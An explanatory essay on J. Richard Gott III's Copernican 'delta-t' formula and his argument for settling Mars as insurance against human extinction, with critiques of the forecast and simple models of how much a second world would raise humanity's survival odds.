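# J. Richard Gott III's case for settling Mars as insurance against human extinction

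## Gott's formula and the case he built on it

J. Richard Gott III (born 1947) is an American cosmologist who has spent most of his career at Princeton University. According to The Space Show's *Dr. J. Richard Gott*, he predicted the spongelike clustering of galaxies and found exact solutions of Einstein's equations for cosmic strings, which are hypothetical threads of concentrated energy. Since the 1990s he has also argued that humanity should found a colony on Mars soon, because living on only one planet is risky and human spaceflight may end before people settle another.

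Gott's argument starts from the Copernican principle, the assumption that an observer's place in space or time is unlikely to be special. It is named after Nicolaus Copernicus, the 16th-century astronomer who proposed that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, and cosmologists have relied on it ever since. When Edwin Hubble found other galaxies receding from ours in every direction, cosmologists concluded that observers in every galaxy must see the same thing, not that ours was at the centre of a great explosion. The Big Bang models grew from that conclusion. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, argues that the principle succeeds because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. His own contribution was to apply this reasoning to moments in time.

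### From a thing's age to its future

Suppose someone comes upon a thing at a random moment of its existence. Call its past duration *p*, its future duration *f*, and the fraction of its life that has already gone by *r*. Then

*r* = *p* / (*p* + *f*), which rearranges to *f* = *p* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

"A random moment" means that *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There is therefore a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of that interval, between 1/40 and 39/40. At the lower end, one part in forty has passed and thirty-nine remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the upper end the proportions reverse, and the future is 1/39 as long as the past. Between those ends lies the 95% formula:

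*p*/39 < *f* < 39*p*, with 95% confidence.

The same reasoning gives the median forecast. There is a 50% chance that *r* is below one half, in which case a thing's future will be longer than its past. So it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, gives the general rule that the chance of the future exceeding *Y* times the past is 1/(1 + *Y*). Setting *Y* to 1 gives the median forecast, and setting it to 39 gives the 2.5% chance of exceeding the upper limit. Gott calls this inference the delta-t argument.

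Gott first used his formula at the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, between Harvard and graduate school at Princeton. The Wall was eight years old, and he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. He was there on holiday, so the timing of his visit had nothing to do with when the Wall went up or would come down. He therefore gave himself a 50% chance of being somewhere in the middle two quarters of its life. If one quarter had passed, the Wall would last 24 more years, and if three quarters had passed, it would last 2⅔ more. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, in November 1989.

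One success on a 50% forecast is about as impressive as correctly calling one coin toss. The 95% formula would have given a range from about 75 days to 312 years, which is much more likely to be right but much less useful for planning.

Gott limits where the rule applies. A wedding guest should not use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there to see the beginning. It also fails for the universe as a whole, since intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and could not have been present for its early history. He grants that statistics on how long similar things have lasted, where they exist, may give a narrower and better estimate. He argues that none exist for humanity, because nobody has data on how long other intelligent species last. Critics dispute that such limited knowledge can support his conclusions.

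### The forecast for humanity

Gott takes the age of *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives the range for how much longer the species will last, with 95% confidence: about 5,100 to 7.8 million years. The median forecast is another 200,000 years.

He then compares this with the fossil record. Mammal species last 2 million years on average. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the Neanderthals 300,000. Gott models mammal lifespans with an exponential distribution, which assumes that a species faces the same risk of extinction every year. On that model, a randomly chosen mammal species will last another 50,000 to 7.4 million years, with 95% confidence.

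One of these estimates uses only the age of the human species, while the other uses only the record of mammals and treats humans as just another mammal species. Yet their upper limits are nearly the same. Gott calls the similarity "sobering", since one might have hoped that intelligence would help a species last longer. He told the American broadcaster PBS in about 1998 that humans are smarter than other species but have not been around much longer than the time scale on which species typically vanish.

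The match is looser than the upper limits suggest. The lower limits differ by a factor of ten, and the exponential model gives a random mammal species a median of about 1.4 million more years, seven times Gott's median for humanity. The top of his range is also about 1,500 times the bottom, so the range would overlap with many other estimates. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that humanity's age so far does not set it apart from species that went extinct.

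In his 1997 essay, Gott applies the Copernican principle again to answer optimists who point out that no other mammal has had medicine, computers or rockets. If some discovery of this century guaranteed our descendants a billion-year future, nearly all intelligent observers in our lineage would live after it, and each of us should expect to be among them. He therefore asks optimists why they are not already intelligent machines or genetically engineered. The question has force only if one accepts that a person can be treated as a random draw from all the observers in the lineage, including those not yet born.

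### The case for a colony

Put as numbered premises, Gott's case runs as follows.

1. Species that stay on Earth go extinct, typically within a few million years.
2. A second, self-supporting world would give humanity another chance of surviving.
3. Human spaceflight may end before anyone has founded such a world.
4. A small colony on Mars is affordable now.
5. Humanity should therefore found one now.

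The first premise rests on the fossils and the forecast just described. The second, the insurance claim, is that a self-supporting colony, one that could survive and grow if all supplies from Earth stopped, would raise humanity's chance of long-term survival, perhaps by as much as a factor of two in Gott's estimate. He supports the third by applying the delta-t argument to human spaceflight, which began only in 1961 and so probably has a much shorter future than the species. The fourth concerns engineering and budgets, and he defends it by adding up the tonnage NASA has already launched.

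All the urgency in Gott's case comes from the third premise. His own formula gives humanity a 97.5% chance of surviving at least another 5,100 years, and if extinction were the only risk, a colony founded in the year 4000 would serve almost as well as one founded in 2050. Gott does not claim that extinction is close, but he fears that people will have given up spaceflight by the time they see it coming. In 2007 he judged the spaceflight program far more likely to end soon than humanity itself. The colony also has to be self-supporting for this reason, since a base that needed supply ships could not outlast the program that sent them.

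### How the case developed

Gott published the formula in *Nature* on 27 May 1993, in a paper called *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects*. He included forecasts for both the human species and human spaceflight, which was then 32 years old, so he already had the first and third premises of his case.

Four years later, in *New Scientist*, Gott used his forecasts to argue for settling Mars. He wrote that the success of NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission had reminded him of what his argument implied. He described colonies as an insurance policy and added that colonists might one day return to repopulate a ruined Earth. He also argued against waiting a few centuries for technology to make settlement easy, because in the meantime civilization might collapse, the technology might be lost, or the money might run out. As evidence, he cited how the target date for reaching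 Mars had slipped. In 1969 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun planned to have astronauts there by 1982, and in 1989 President George Bush proposed 2019. The essay also included an early version of Gott's later plan, a one-way mission of eight people whose descendants would do most of the work of settling Mars.

The same argument leads Gott not to expect humans to colonize the whole Galaxy. If they did, and their numbers grew a billionfold, anyone alive today would be among the first billionth of all humans ever born. Gott puts the chance of that at about one in a billion. With only a few nearby colonies, our position would be far less unusual, so he thinks they are a realistic goal.

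Gott spoke to PBS of "a brief window of opportunity" and gave a political reason for wanting permanent settlers: people living in a colony would vote to continue it, whereas voters on Earth might not. He addressed the subject at a Royal Society of Canada symposium in November 1998, and his contribution appeared in the proceedings as Gott (1999), *The Copernican principle and human survivability*. Meanwhile, the science writer Timothy Ferris was bringing the method to a wider public. In *How to Predict Everything*, Ferris (1999) told readers of *The New Yorker* about the Berlin Wall and the 44 New York plays and musicals whose closing dates Gott had set out to predict.

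Gott's 2001 book *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe* is mostly about physics, but he later cited it as the source of the mammal calculation. Two short essays from the same year, *Why should we colonize space?* and *The Future of the Space Program*, dealt directly with policy. In his 2007 paper, he cites both essays and the Canadian one for the claim that an early end to spaceflight would leave humanity stranded.

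That 2007 conference paper is the fullest version of the case. Gott reports further tests of the formula, including one on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day the *Nature* paper came out, where it had held in 94.55% of the decided cases. He also estimates the chance that humanity will ever settle another planet. Everyone alive was born on the first planet that humans have inhabited, and by treating planets as he treats years, he gets a 50% chance that there will be at least a second. Human spaceflight was 45 years old when he was writing, in 2006, so by the median forecast it had an even chance of lasting another 45. He proposes founding a self-supporting colony on Mars within that time.

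The best-known article on the subject is John Tierney's "A Survival Imperative for Space Colonization", published in the *New York Times* on 17 July 2007, which gave Gott's argument its famous deadline. According to The Space Review's *Diversifying our planetary portfolio*, the claim was that humanity needs a working colony on Mars within 46 years to ensure its long-term survival. The number is Gott's 45, updated for one more year. The delta-t argument treats every point in the space age as equally probable, so the space age is as likely to end within another 46 years as to last longer. By Gott's reasoning, a colony that took the full 46 years to found would therefore have a 50% chance of coming too late. The Space Review wrongly explains the number as the result of assuming that today is most probably the midpoint of the space age.

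In September 2007 Gott returned to *New Scientist* with *Why humans must leave Earth* (Gott, 2007), which addresses the view that automated probes explore the solar system more cheaply and safely than people do. That may well be true of exploration, but a probe cannot carry on the species. A year later, at the IdeaFestival in Louisville, he argued that a country that spends billions on defense should regard a permanent move into space as a defense strategy, according to an account of the talk in Centauri Dreams' *A Copernican Space Imperative* (2008).

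A short note from 2009, *A Goal for the Human Spaceflight Program*, added a new argument for the second premise. Gilster (2012) quotes it at length in *Space Exploration*. Gott argues that nobody can predict what will end the human species, since by definition it will be something the species has never experienced, so nobody can know how best to spend money on preventing it. Colonies would help whatever the cause. He compares this to the library of Alexandria. Sophocles wrote 120 plays, and seven survive because someone kept copies elsewhere. The argument from definition doesn't fully support his conclusion, because although no past epidemic or asteroid has wiped out humanity, people have learned a good deal from the smaller ones about what to guard against. Gott himself says in the note that efforts to protect the Earth should continue alongside colonization.

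By 2017 Stephen Hawking was warning that humanity had 100 years to leave the planet. In DW's *A tale of two camps and possibly two planets* (2017), a German interviewer asked Gott whether he agreed, and Gott said that he did and had been saying so for many years. But Hawking's 100 years was the time left before some disaster wiped people out, while Gott pointed to the age of the space program, about 55 years, and to the danger that a president would cancel it as Richard Nixon had cut off Apollo. Gott also noted that island species tend to go extinct because they live in only one place.

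Gott was still making the case in November 2024, when he repeated it to his friend and former Princeton colleague Neil deGrasse Tyson in StarTalk's *A Cosmic Conversation with J. Richard Gott III*. This time he used the analogy of the *Titanic*, whose passengers were reluctant to board the first lifeboats because the ship was more comfortable. He recalled that Carl Sagan had once written to him calling his argument the best one for going to Mars. He also recalled sharing a platform with Elon Musk, who said he liked the survival arguments but had thought people could go just for fun. By Gott's account, Musk has used the survival argument since. Tyson thought that any foreseeable disaster would be cheaper to prevent than to escape, and the only argument he could embrace was that something unforeseen might strike.

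## How long the chance to settle other worlds may last

Human spaceflight began on 12 April 1961, when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Gott has forecast several times since 1993 how much longer it will last, and the answer changes each time because his only input is how long human spaceflight has existed. The 1993 and 2006 figures below follow his 2007 paper, and those for about 1998 follow his interview with PBS. The last row applies the same formula to December 2026.

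| Date of forecast | Age of human spaceflight | 95% range for its future | Even odds of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 32 years | 10 months to 1,248 years | 2025 |
| About 1998 | 37 years | 11 months to 1,443 years | 2035 |
| 2006 | 45 years | 14 months to 1,755 years | 2051 |
| December 2026 | 65.6 years | 1.7 to 2,560 years | 2092 |

The even-odds date moves two years later for every year that people keep flying in space, one because the calendar has advanced and one because spaceflight is a year older. This is not a flaw, because applying the formula again at a later date gives the same probabilities as keeping the old forecast and ruling out the dates that have passed. The philosophers Monton and Kierland showed this in 2006 in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*.

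In his 2007 paper, Gott gave human spaceflight an even chance of lasting at least another 45 years. Twenty of those years have now passed, and by the same formula its chance of reaching 2051 is 73%. The 1993 forecast gave it an even chance of lasting past 2025. Astronauts were still flying then, but that is little evidence for or against the forecast, which gave both outcomes the same chance.

The formula also gives the risk for any stretch of the future. *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a Crooked Timber blog post critical of Gott, quotes the general form, in which the chance that a thing's future lasts between *a* and *b* times its past is 1/(*a* + 1) − 1/(*b* + 1). For human spaceflight today, that means a 13% chance of ending within ten years and a 10% chance of ending in the ten years after that. If the formula holds, the risk is highest at the start, so delay is most dangerous now.

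### What would have to end

These numbers depend on what counts as the program. By starting with a Soviet flight, Gott treats the crewed flights of all countries as one program. But he fears that a government will cut off the money, and one government can stop without ending crewed flight. The United States could not launch its own astronauts between the last Space Shuttle flight in July 2011 and May 2020, so they rode on Russian rockets. China has launched crews since October 2003. By Gott's method, its program alone, now 23 years old, has an even chance of lasting at least another 23 years.

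In 1997 Gott explained that his upper limit of 1,248 years applied to the total number of years of human spaceflight still to come, however many periods of inactivity fell between them. On that reading, spaceflight ends only when people stop flying in space for good, so the chance to settle Mars would still be open after a pause of fifty years.

A colony requires the ability to carry people to another world, which humans have had far less consistently than the ability to fly in space at all. Twelve men walked on the Moon (Dunn, 2026, *NASA's Apollo lunar lander put astronauts on the moon*). The last of them left in December 1972, and for the next 53 years nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred kilometres up where space stations fly. Four astronauts ended that gap in April 2026, when Artemis II flew around the Moon without landing (Howell, 2026, *What comes after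 the moon*). Artemis III will stay in low Earth orbit in 2027 to test docking with lunar landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing (Pester and Turner, 2026, *Artemis III crew revealed*), so the next landing must wait for a later mission.

In 1997 Gott worried that a day might come when nobody alive could say "I walked on the Moon". Four of the twelve people who had walked there were still living at the start of 2025. The youngest of them was born in October 1935, so any survivors are now in their nineties, and a difference of a few years could determine whether someone else walks on the Moon before the last of them dies.

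The history of Moon flight gives some support to both Gott and his critics. The United States, the richest country in the world, gave up the ability to send people to the Moon after it had already paid for it, and two generations passed before it sent anyone back, even to fly past. The chance to settle other worlds has therefore already closed once if it depends on an unbroken program, but it has stayed open throughout if it depends only on being able to start again.

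### Precedents, and the case against waiting

Gott's other historical examples are the Egyptian pyramids and the voyages of the Chinese admiral Zheng He, whose fleets reached Africa. Both projects were expensive and eventually stopped. The voyages are the closer parallel to spaceflight, because a single court paid for them and ended them in 1433, after 28 years.

These examples are all projects that ended, but a fair sample would include some that continued or resumed. Portuguese ships reached the East African coast in 1498, 65 years after the Chinese voyages stopped, and ocean travel between the continents has continued ever since. The history of the South Pole is a closer match to that of the Moon. Two expeditions reached the Pole in the southern summer of 1911–12, nobody stood there again until 1956, and people have lived there continuously since shortly afterward. Gott's precedents show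 that a state can abandon a great project for good, but not how often that happens or whether someone else usually takes the project up.

Gott uses Apollo to answer people who would rather wait for cheaper technology. He told PBS that he remembered people in the 1960s proposing to put off the Moon landing until the 1990s, when it would be much easier. By the 1990s it was harder, because governments were willing to spend less. He wrote in 1997 that people might never have gone to the Moon if they had waited.

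Gott's case against waiting depends on his forecast of how long spaceflight will last. By his formula, the chance that spaceflight ends during a wait of *W* years is *W* divided by the sum of *W* and spaceflight's present age. For a wait of 200 years, the chance is 75%, a risk that few savings on rockets could justify. Someone who expected spaceflight to face a steady risk of one in a thousand each year would put the chance at only 18%, and might reasonably wait.

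### Whether age alone can support the forecast

The physicist Carlton Caves has made the most sustained criticism of that forecast. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he grants that a random visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's life, but denies that a visitor who knows the thing's age can infer anything from this about its future.

His argument depends on the prior *w*(*T*), the probabilities one assigns to a thing's total duration *T* before taking its present age into account.

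1. The visitor finds the thing in progress. Long-lived things are more likely to be under way at any given moment, so each duration gains weight in proportion to its length: *T* × *w*(*T*).
2. The visitor learns that its age is *p*. A thing that lasts *T* years passes through every age from 0 to *T* at the same rate, so the probability density of catching it at age *p* is 1/*T*, provided *T* is at least *p*.
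3. Multiplying the two gives *T* × *w*(*T*) × 1/*T* = *w*(*T*).

The factors of *T* cancel, so the visitor has learned only that the thing did not end before age *p*. The relative probabilities of longer durations do not change. Gott's rule follows only if the prior was proportional to 1/*T*². With that prior, the risk of ending in any year is 1 divided by the thing's age, whatever that age is. Caves concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

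People have a well-known typical lifespan. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) describes a baseball fan who announces that half the crowd are in the first half of their lives, which is true but uninteresting. The fan then tells a 60-year-old that he has a 50% chance of reaching 120, which is interesting but absurd. In 1999, Caves had collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten. Caves bet that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor. Gott declined, saying that he didn't do bets and that the rule applied to a random dog from the whole sample. All six dogs died before reaching twice their age, so Caves would have won every bet.

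Gott replied in 2007 that the rule's predictions should hold for at least 92% of the 24 dogs, and that picking out the oldest dogs makes them special by definition. His reply defends the rule's average success, but it does not help someone who has one old dog, or one space program, and knows its age.

His better reply rests on the lack of data. P. Buch had argued in *Nature* in 1994, as Caves reports, that Gott could not derive a forecast from a random arrival without a prior. Gott answered with a prior proportional to 1/*T*, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended for positive quantities of unknown size. Combined with the 1/*T* in the second step above, it gives exactly the 95% formula. Gott accepts that with real data on durations, the extra weight for long-lived things would cancel the effect of age. But nobody has data on the space programs of other intelligent species,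 and he argues that a prior based on speculation would be no better than Jeffreys's.

Caves objects that this leaves out the factor of *T* from the first step. Gott answers that someone who does not know the typical duration gets a prior of 1/*T* even after including that factor. Caves's own prior of 1/*T*² also becomes 1/*T* once the factor is included, so the two agree on what complete ignorance of time scales would imply, but they disagree about how ignorant anyone really is.

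Monton and Kierland make the best case for using a thing's age to predict how long it will last. They imagine a visitor to a park who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. Most people would expect the second to go on for longer. They reply to Caves that a visitor may apply the vague prior directly to things that exist now, with the factor of *T* already included. They add that the cancellation depends on assumptions about when things start and when people come across them, and that evidence could show either to be wrong. But they defend only the general thesis that greater age often points to a longer future, not Gott's exact numbers. They concede that people often, perhaps always, know more about a thing than its age, and that this knowledge should change the prior.

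People know a good deal more about spaceflight. Governments change every few years, and vehicles wear out after decades. Caves suggests that the fate of any human institution depends on the 30-year length of a generation and on the human lifespan, since loyalty and management change over those periods. Gott's own work shows how such knowledge can narrow a prediction. In May 1993, his formula predicted that President Bill Clinton would remain in office for another 3 to 4,953 days. When Gott used the constitutional limits and the record of earlier presidents, the range narrowed to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795.

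Including a time scale does not make the outlook for spaceflight much brighter, however. Caves offers a family of models for the journal *Nature* with a scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime. At one end is Gott's rule, at the other is a constant risk of one in 60 each year, and in between the risk falls with age, but more slowly than Gott assumes. Applied to human spaceflight at its present age, they give these chances of survival:

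| Model | Another 45 years | Another 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 59% | 12% |
| Intermediate model | 54% | 2% |
| Constant risk of 1 in 60 a year | 47% | 0.02% |

Over the period that matters for Gott's plan, the three answers are close, and the critic's are the more pessimistic. Much depends on the choice of 60 years, since a constant scale of 1,000 years would raise the first figure to 96%. Someone who thinks spaceflight will last as long as seafaring can therefore reject Gott's urgency, but needs evidence that it will. Showing that the delta-t argument fails is not enough, because the length of the chance would then be unknown and may still be short.

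### Whether the same reasoning predicts failure

Spaceflight may end soon if we occupy an ordinary position in time, and humanity may never get far from Earth if we are ordinary among observers. Gott accepts much of this and gives humanity only a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the whole Galaxy.

Gott uses similar reasoning to answer the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked why no extraterrestrials have turned up if intelligent life is common. We live on our home planet, Gott argues, so unless we are unusual, a significant fraction of all intelligent observers must live on theirs. Because he counts observers rather than civilizations, even a few very successful colonizers could dominate the total. Suppose that one civilization in a million filled its galaxy and grew a billionfold. Colonists would then outnumber the people of all the civilizations that stayed at home by a thousand to one.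 Since we are not colonists, Gott infers that far fewer than one civilization in a million succeeds on this scale.

Gott used the same reasoning when he asked people who expected technology to secure a billion-year future why they were not already intelligent machines or genetically engineered. He added that living among great inventions is no sign of a special moment, because most people are born in populous centuries, which produce many discoveries. A sceptic about space colonies could similarly ask Gott why he was not born in one.

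Gott answers that predicting a single colony claims much less than predicting a billion-year future, and he tries to calculate the odds of one. He starts from a problem posed by Jeffreys, in which a traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and wants to know how many trams the town has, if they are numbered from 1 upwards. With the vague prior, there is a 50% chance that the town has at least 200. Gott treats Earth as tram number 1, which gives a 50% chance that humans will settle a second planet. He therefore calls a colony a realistic goal, but warns that failure is equally likely.

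The figure is too high even on his own assumptions. Jeffreys's formula treats the number of trams as continuous, which makes little difference for tram 100 (counting whole trams gives 49.9% instead of 50%) but a large difference for planet 1. If the prior for a total of *n* planets is proportional to 1/*n*, and the chance of being born on the first of them is also 1/*n*, then the probability of *n* planets given that we were born on the first is proportional to 1/*n*². The probabilities for 1, 2, 3 and more planets are therefore in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/9 and so on, and these terms add up to π²/6, or about 1.645. The chance that Earth remains the only one is 1/1.645, or 61%, which leaves 39% for a second planet.

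A deeper problem is the assumption that a person is equally likely to be born on any of the planets. If Mars held a few million people and Earth held billions, nearly everyone would be born on Earth whether or not the colony existed, so being born here would be almost no evidence about whether humans will settle Mars. Without that assumption, the vague prior doesn't give a figure either, because the terms 1/*n* add up to infinity. So neither 50% nor 39% is a sound estimate of humanity's chance of settling a second planet, and that chance has to be judged from engineering and politics.

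Gott can consistently urge people to settle Mars while telling them the odds are poor, just as a doctor can recommend a treatment that improves a poor prognosis. In Bayesian terms, the final odds of a colony are the odds on other grounds multiplied by a factor for how surprising our position would be if the colony came about. Gott's argument supplies that factor, while planning and money affect the odds on other grounds. If they raise those odds tenfold, the final odds also rise tenfold, whatever the factor is.

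The size of that factor depends on how many people the future would contain. A Mars colony of a few million would leave our position ordinary and barely lower the odds. A future that doubled the number of humans who ever live would halve the odds, and one that filled the Galaxy would divide them by a billion. This fits Gott's preference for a few nearby colonies but is harder to reconcile with some of the benefits he claims for them. In 2007 he argued that colonies can found other colonies and that Mars might send an expedition to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. By his own reasoning, such expansion is less likely the more people it would add.

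## Whether a second world would improve humanity's odds

In his 2007 paper, Gott wrote that one colony "might as much as double our long term survival prospects", because humanity would have two chances instead of one. Ten years later he told DW that settling Mars would "perhaps double" those chances. In the 2007 wording, doubling is the upper limit for a single colony, not a forecast.

Gott also thinks colonists might resettle a ruined Earth and found colonies of their own. He points out that the first words spoken on the Moon were in English because England had planted a colony in North America that later sent the astronauts.

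### What doubling would take

Gott offers no calculation for the factor of two. A simple model, which is not his, gives a factor of 1.5. Suppose that each world faces the same constant risk of losing all its people, as Gott assumes for mammal species, and let *L* be the average time that one world lasts. If disasters strike two such worlds independently, the first loss comes after *L*/2 on average, because either world may be hit. The other world then lasts another *L* on average, so humanity survives for an average of 1.5*L*. The average does not double because the second world is at risk from the start and may be lost before the first.

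Gott's words better describe the chance of surviving until some distant date. If each of two independent worlds has a 10% chance of lasting that long, the chance that at least one does is 19%. If each has a 1% chance, the combined chance is 1.99%. The ratio of the combined chance to the chance for one world approaches two as the date gets later, so Gott's upper limit is correct for two equal and independent worlds. Over shorter periods, a second world raises the chance of survival by a smaller factor but reduces the risk of extinction by a larger one. If each world has a 2.5% risk of failing, the risk that both fail is about 0.06%.

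Average survival is the easier measure to use when the worlds are neither equal nor independent.

| Assumption | Average survival of humanity |
|---|---|
| One world | *L* |
| Two equal, independent worlds | 1.5*L* |
| Two equal worlds, half of each world's risk shared | 1.33*L* |
| Two independent worlds, Mars ten times as fragile as Earth | 1.009*L* |
| Two equal, independent worlds, with a dead world resettled after *L* on average | 2*L* |

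The third row includes common-cause catastrophes, which destroy both worlds through a single event or by spreading from one world to the other. If they make up half the risk, the colony increases humanity's average survival time by a third instead of a half.

In the fourth row, Mars adds less than 1% because Earth has only a one in eleven chance of failing first, and if it does, the colony outlives it by an average of only a tenth of *L*. A young colony would probably be in this position, and its value as insurance would grow only as it became sturdier.

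The last row introduces recolonization, the resettling of a destroyed world by survivors on the other. If each world fails at a rate *r*, so that *L* = 1/*r*, and survivors resettle a dead world at a rate *m*, humanity's average survival is

(3*r* + *m*) / (2*r*²).

With no recolonization, *m* is zero and the formula gives 1.5*L* again. The average reaches 2*L* when *m* equals *r*, meaning survivors take as long to resettle a dead world as a world usually lasts. That is very slow if worlds last hundreds of thousands of years. If survivors resettled in a tenth of a world's usual lifetime, the average would be 6.5*L*, far more than Gott's factor of two.

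But recolonization requires spaceflight, and Gott wants a colony because he fears that Earth will lose the ability to fly in space. An Earth without rockets could not replace a failed colony, and Martians could resettle Earth only after building rockets. Common-cause catastrophes also limit the benefit of a second world, because they leave no one to resettle either planet. If they make up half the risk, average survival stays below 2*L* no matter how quickly people recolonize.

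Founding more colonies helps too, but each one adds less than the last. Without recolonization, three equal and independent worlds last 1.83*L* on average and four last 2.08*L*, so doubling the average takes four worlds. Any fixed number of worlds will eventually fail. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that something with a constant risk of dying can have a chance of surviving forever if it keeps copying itself and the copies face independent risks. The number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in time requires the same number of extra copies. Indefinite survival therefore depends on colonies founding more colonies, as Gott remarks they can, but this expansion could be far slower than the colonization of the whole Galaxy that he thinks so improbable.

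### Which disasters would reach Mars

A colony's value depends heavily on how many disasters would strike both worlds. In 2007 Gott named disease, climate change and ecological disasters as the usual causes of mammal extinction, and added "those we provide ourselves" without listing them. Nuclear war and engineered viruses are obvious candidates. His favourite example of an extinct species is *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which died out after an asteroid or comet struck the Earth.

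The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, calls two groups of people "catastrophe independent" if a disaster for one need not be a disaster for the other. Settlement removes only the part of the total risk that the groups do not share. The table uses this test to sort the dangers for a colony that no longer needs supplies from Earth.

| Danger | Would it reach Mars? |
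|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact on Earth | No |
| Supervolcano | No |
| Climate change or ecological collapse on Earth | No |
| Natural epidemic | Probably not, since the voyage takes months and colonists could turn a ship away |
| Engineered epidemic | Possibly, if symptoms appear late or someone spreads it on purpose |
| Nuclear war | Only if the colony became a party or a target |
| Nearby supernova, or early expansion of the Sun | Yes |

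Mars is safest from the natural disasters in the first three rows, but humanity has already survived such dangers for some 200,000 years, so the risk in any one century must be low. Gottlieb repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that this record can't be used to judge dangers from technology, which are either recent or still to come. Because people create those dangers, settlers could create them on Mars too. Gottlieb also accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that an artificial intelligence hostile to humanity that reached Earth would probably reach every colony.

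A colony protects most reliably against disasters that are unlikely to happen soon. This is a smaller problem for Gott than for people who expect a catastrophe this century, because he considers hundreds of thousands of years, over which rare natural disasters become likely.

Gott tries to avoid such lists by arguing, in the 2009 note that Gilster quotes, that nobody can predict what will end the species. But then nobody can predict whether the disaster will reach Mars either. A colony would still have some value, because some unknown disasters would surely spare it, but the argument cannot show that this value is anywhere near a factor of two.

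Gott's comparison with the lost plays of Sophocles fits recolonization better than it fits a single spare copy. The seven surviving plays lasted because scribes kept recopying them for nearly two thousand years, until printers took over. Other cities also held copies of the lost plays, but those disappeared as people stopped making new ones.

### Shelter on a damaged Earth

Earth would be easier to live on than Mars after almost any disaster. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, said that nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as the top of Everest or the South Pole. He called mass emigration to Mars a "dangerous delusion", though he hopes a few thrill-seeking pioneers will go. Gott has never proposed mass emigration, but the comparison matters for a small colony too. After an impact or a nuclear war, Earth would still have breathable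 air, oceans and the gravity that human bodies need, so people with the equipment to live on Mars could use it more easily here.

Gott told DW that if amphibians had listened to such arguments, they would still be in the ocean. He compared a chicken's egg to a spacesuit because the egg carries the embryo's watery surroundings onto land. The example shows that life can spread into hostile places, but not that it is safer there.

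In *Settling space is the only sustainable reason for humans to be in space*, Skran argues that settling the Sahara or Antarctica would do nothing to help the species survive, because both are on Earth. This goes too far, since a sealed and self-supporting town in Antarctica could outlast a famine or an epidemic that killed everyone else. The distance to Mars matters in a disaster that no shelter on Earth could withstand. Skran thinks one settlement on Mars would not be nearly enough, and he wants many communities spread across the solar system.

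The philosopher Ian Stoner also prefers protection on Earth. He argued in 2017 that a Mars colony would insure against few threats, and that it is hard to imagine even a large impact killing every human. He joked that the dinosaurs died out because they lacked blankets, not a space program. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), Gottlieb replies that the real alternative to a colony is a huge series of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, and cites doubts about how much well-stocked refuges would help. He adds that asteroid detection systems protect only against asteroids, while the distance to Mars would protect people from a wider range of dangers.

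Gottlieb's bunkers may be larger than necessary. A refuge needs to keep people alive only until they can farm again, which might take years or decades rather than millennia. Builders could bring everything by ship or truck, so the same money would shelter far more people than on Mars. In the model above, a refuge that brought survivors through one in three otherwise fatal disasters would raise humanity's average survival time to 1.5*L*, as much as a fully independent second world without recolonization. If it worked in half of them, the average would be 2*L*.

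Nobody knows whether refuges would work that often, but the comparison shows that Gott needs to do more than prove a colony would help. A government with a fixed budget has to choose the combination of projects that reduces the risk most, and settlement might be too expensive to be included. Gottlieb answers, following Ord, that space settlement inspires people and could attract money that would never go to bunkers. That reply is stronger for private money than for the public funds Gott's plan relies on.

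### Dangers that settlement might create

Émile P. Torres, writing as Phil Torres, argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely. The model so far does not include any danger that a second world might pose to the first.

According to this argument, populations on different worlds would grow apart as evolution and technology changed their bodies and minds and their cultures and languages diverged. They would come to distrust one another, and each would arm to defend itself. The others could not tell whether it was preparing to defend or to attack, so they would arm as well. Political scientists call this spiral the security dilemma.

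On Earth, governments limit such violence, and nuclear powers limit it by threatening to retaliate. Torres doubts that either method would work between the stars. A message to the planet Gliese 581 d takes about 20 years to arrive, too long for any government to keep order. With many civilizations in range, the victims of an attack might not know which one to punish. A civilization that feared its neighbour might therefore strike first.

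Most of this does not apply to a single colony on Mars. Radio signals take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and with only two inhabited worlds, the source of an attack would be easy to guess. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on historical empires, that a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months one way. Mars is well within that limit, while a message to the nearest star would take 4.2 years. The objection is stronger if colonies keep founding new colonies, as Gott hopes.

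Suppose the model also includes a constant rate *w* at which two equal and independent worlds destroy each other in a war. Humanity's average survival time becomes 3/(2*r* + *w*), which falls to *L* when *w* equals *r*. War would therefore cancel the benefit of settlement only if it were as likely as all the other disasters that could end life on one world combined. If the colony were ten times as fragile as Earth, however, the benefit would be so small that a tenth of that risk would cancel it.

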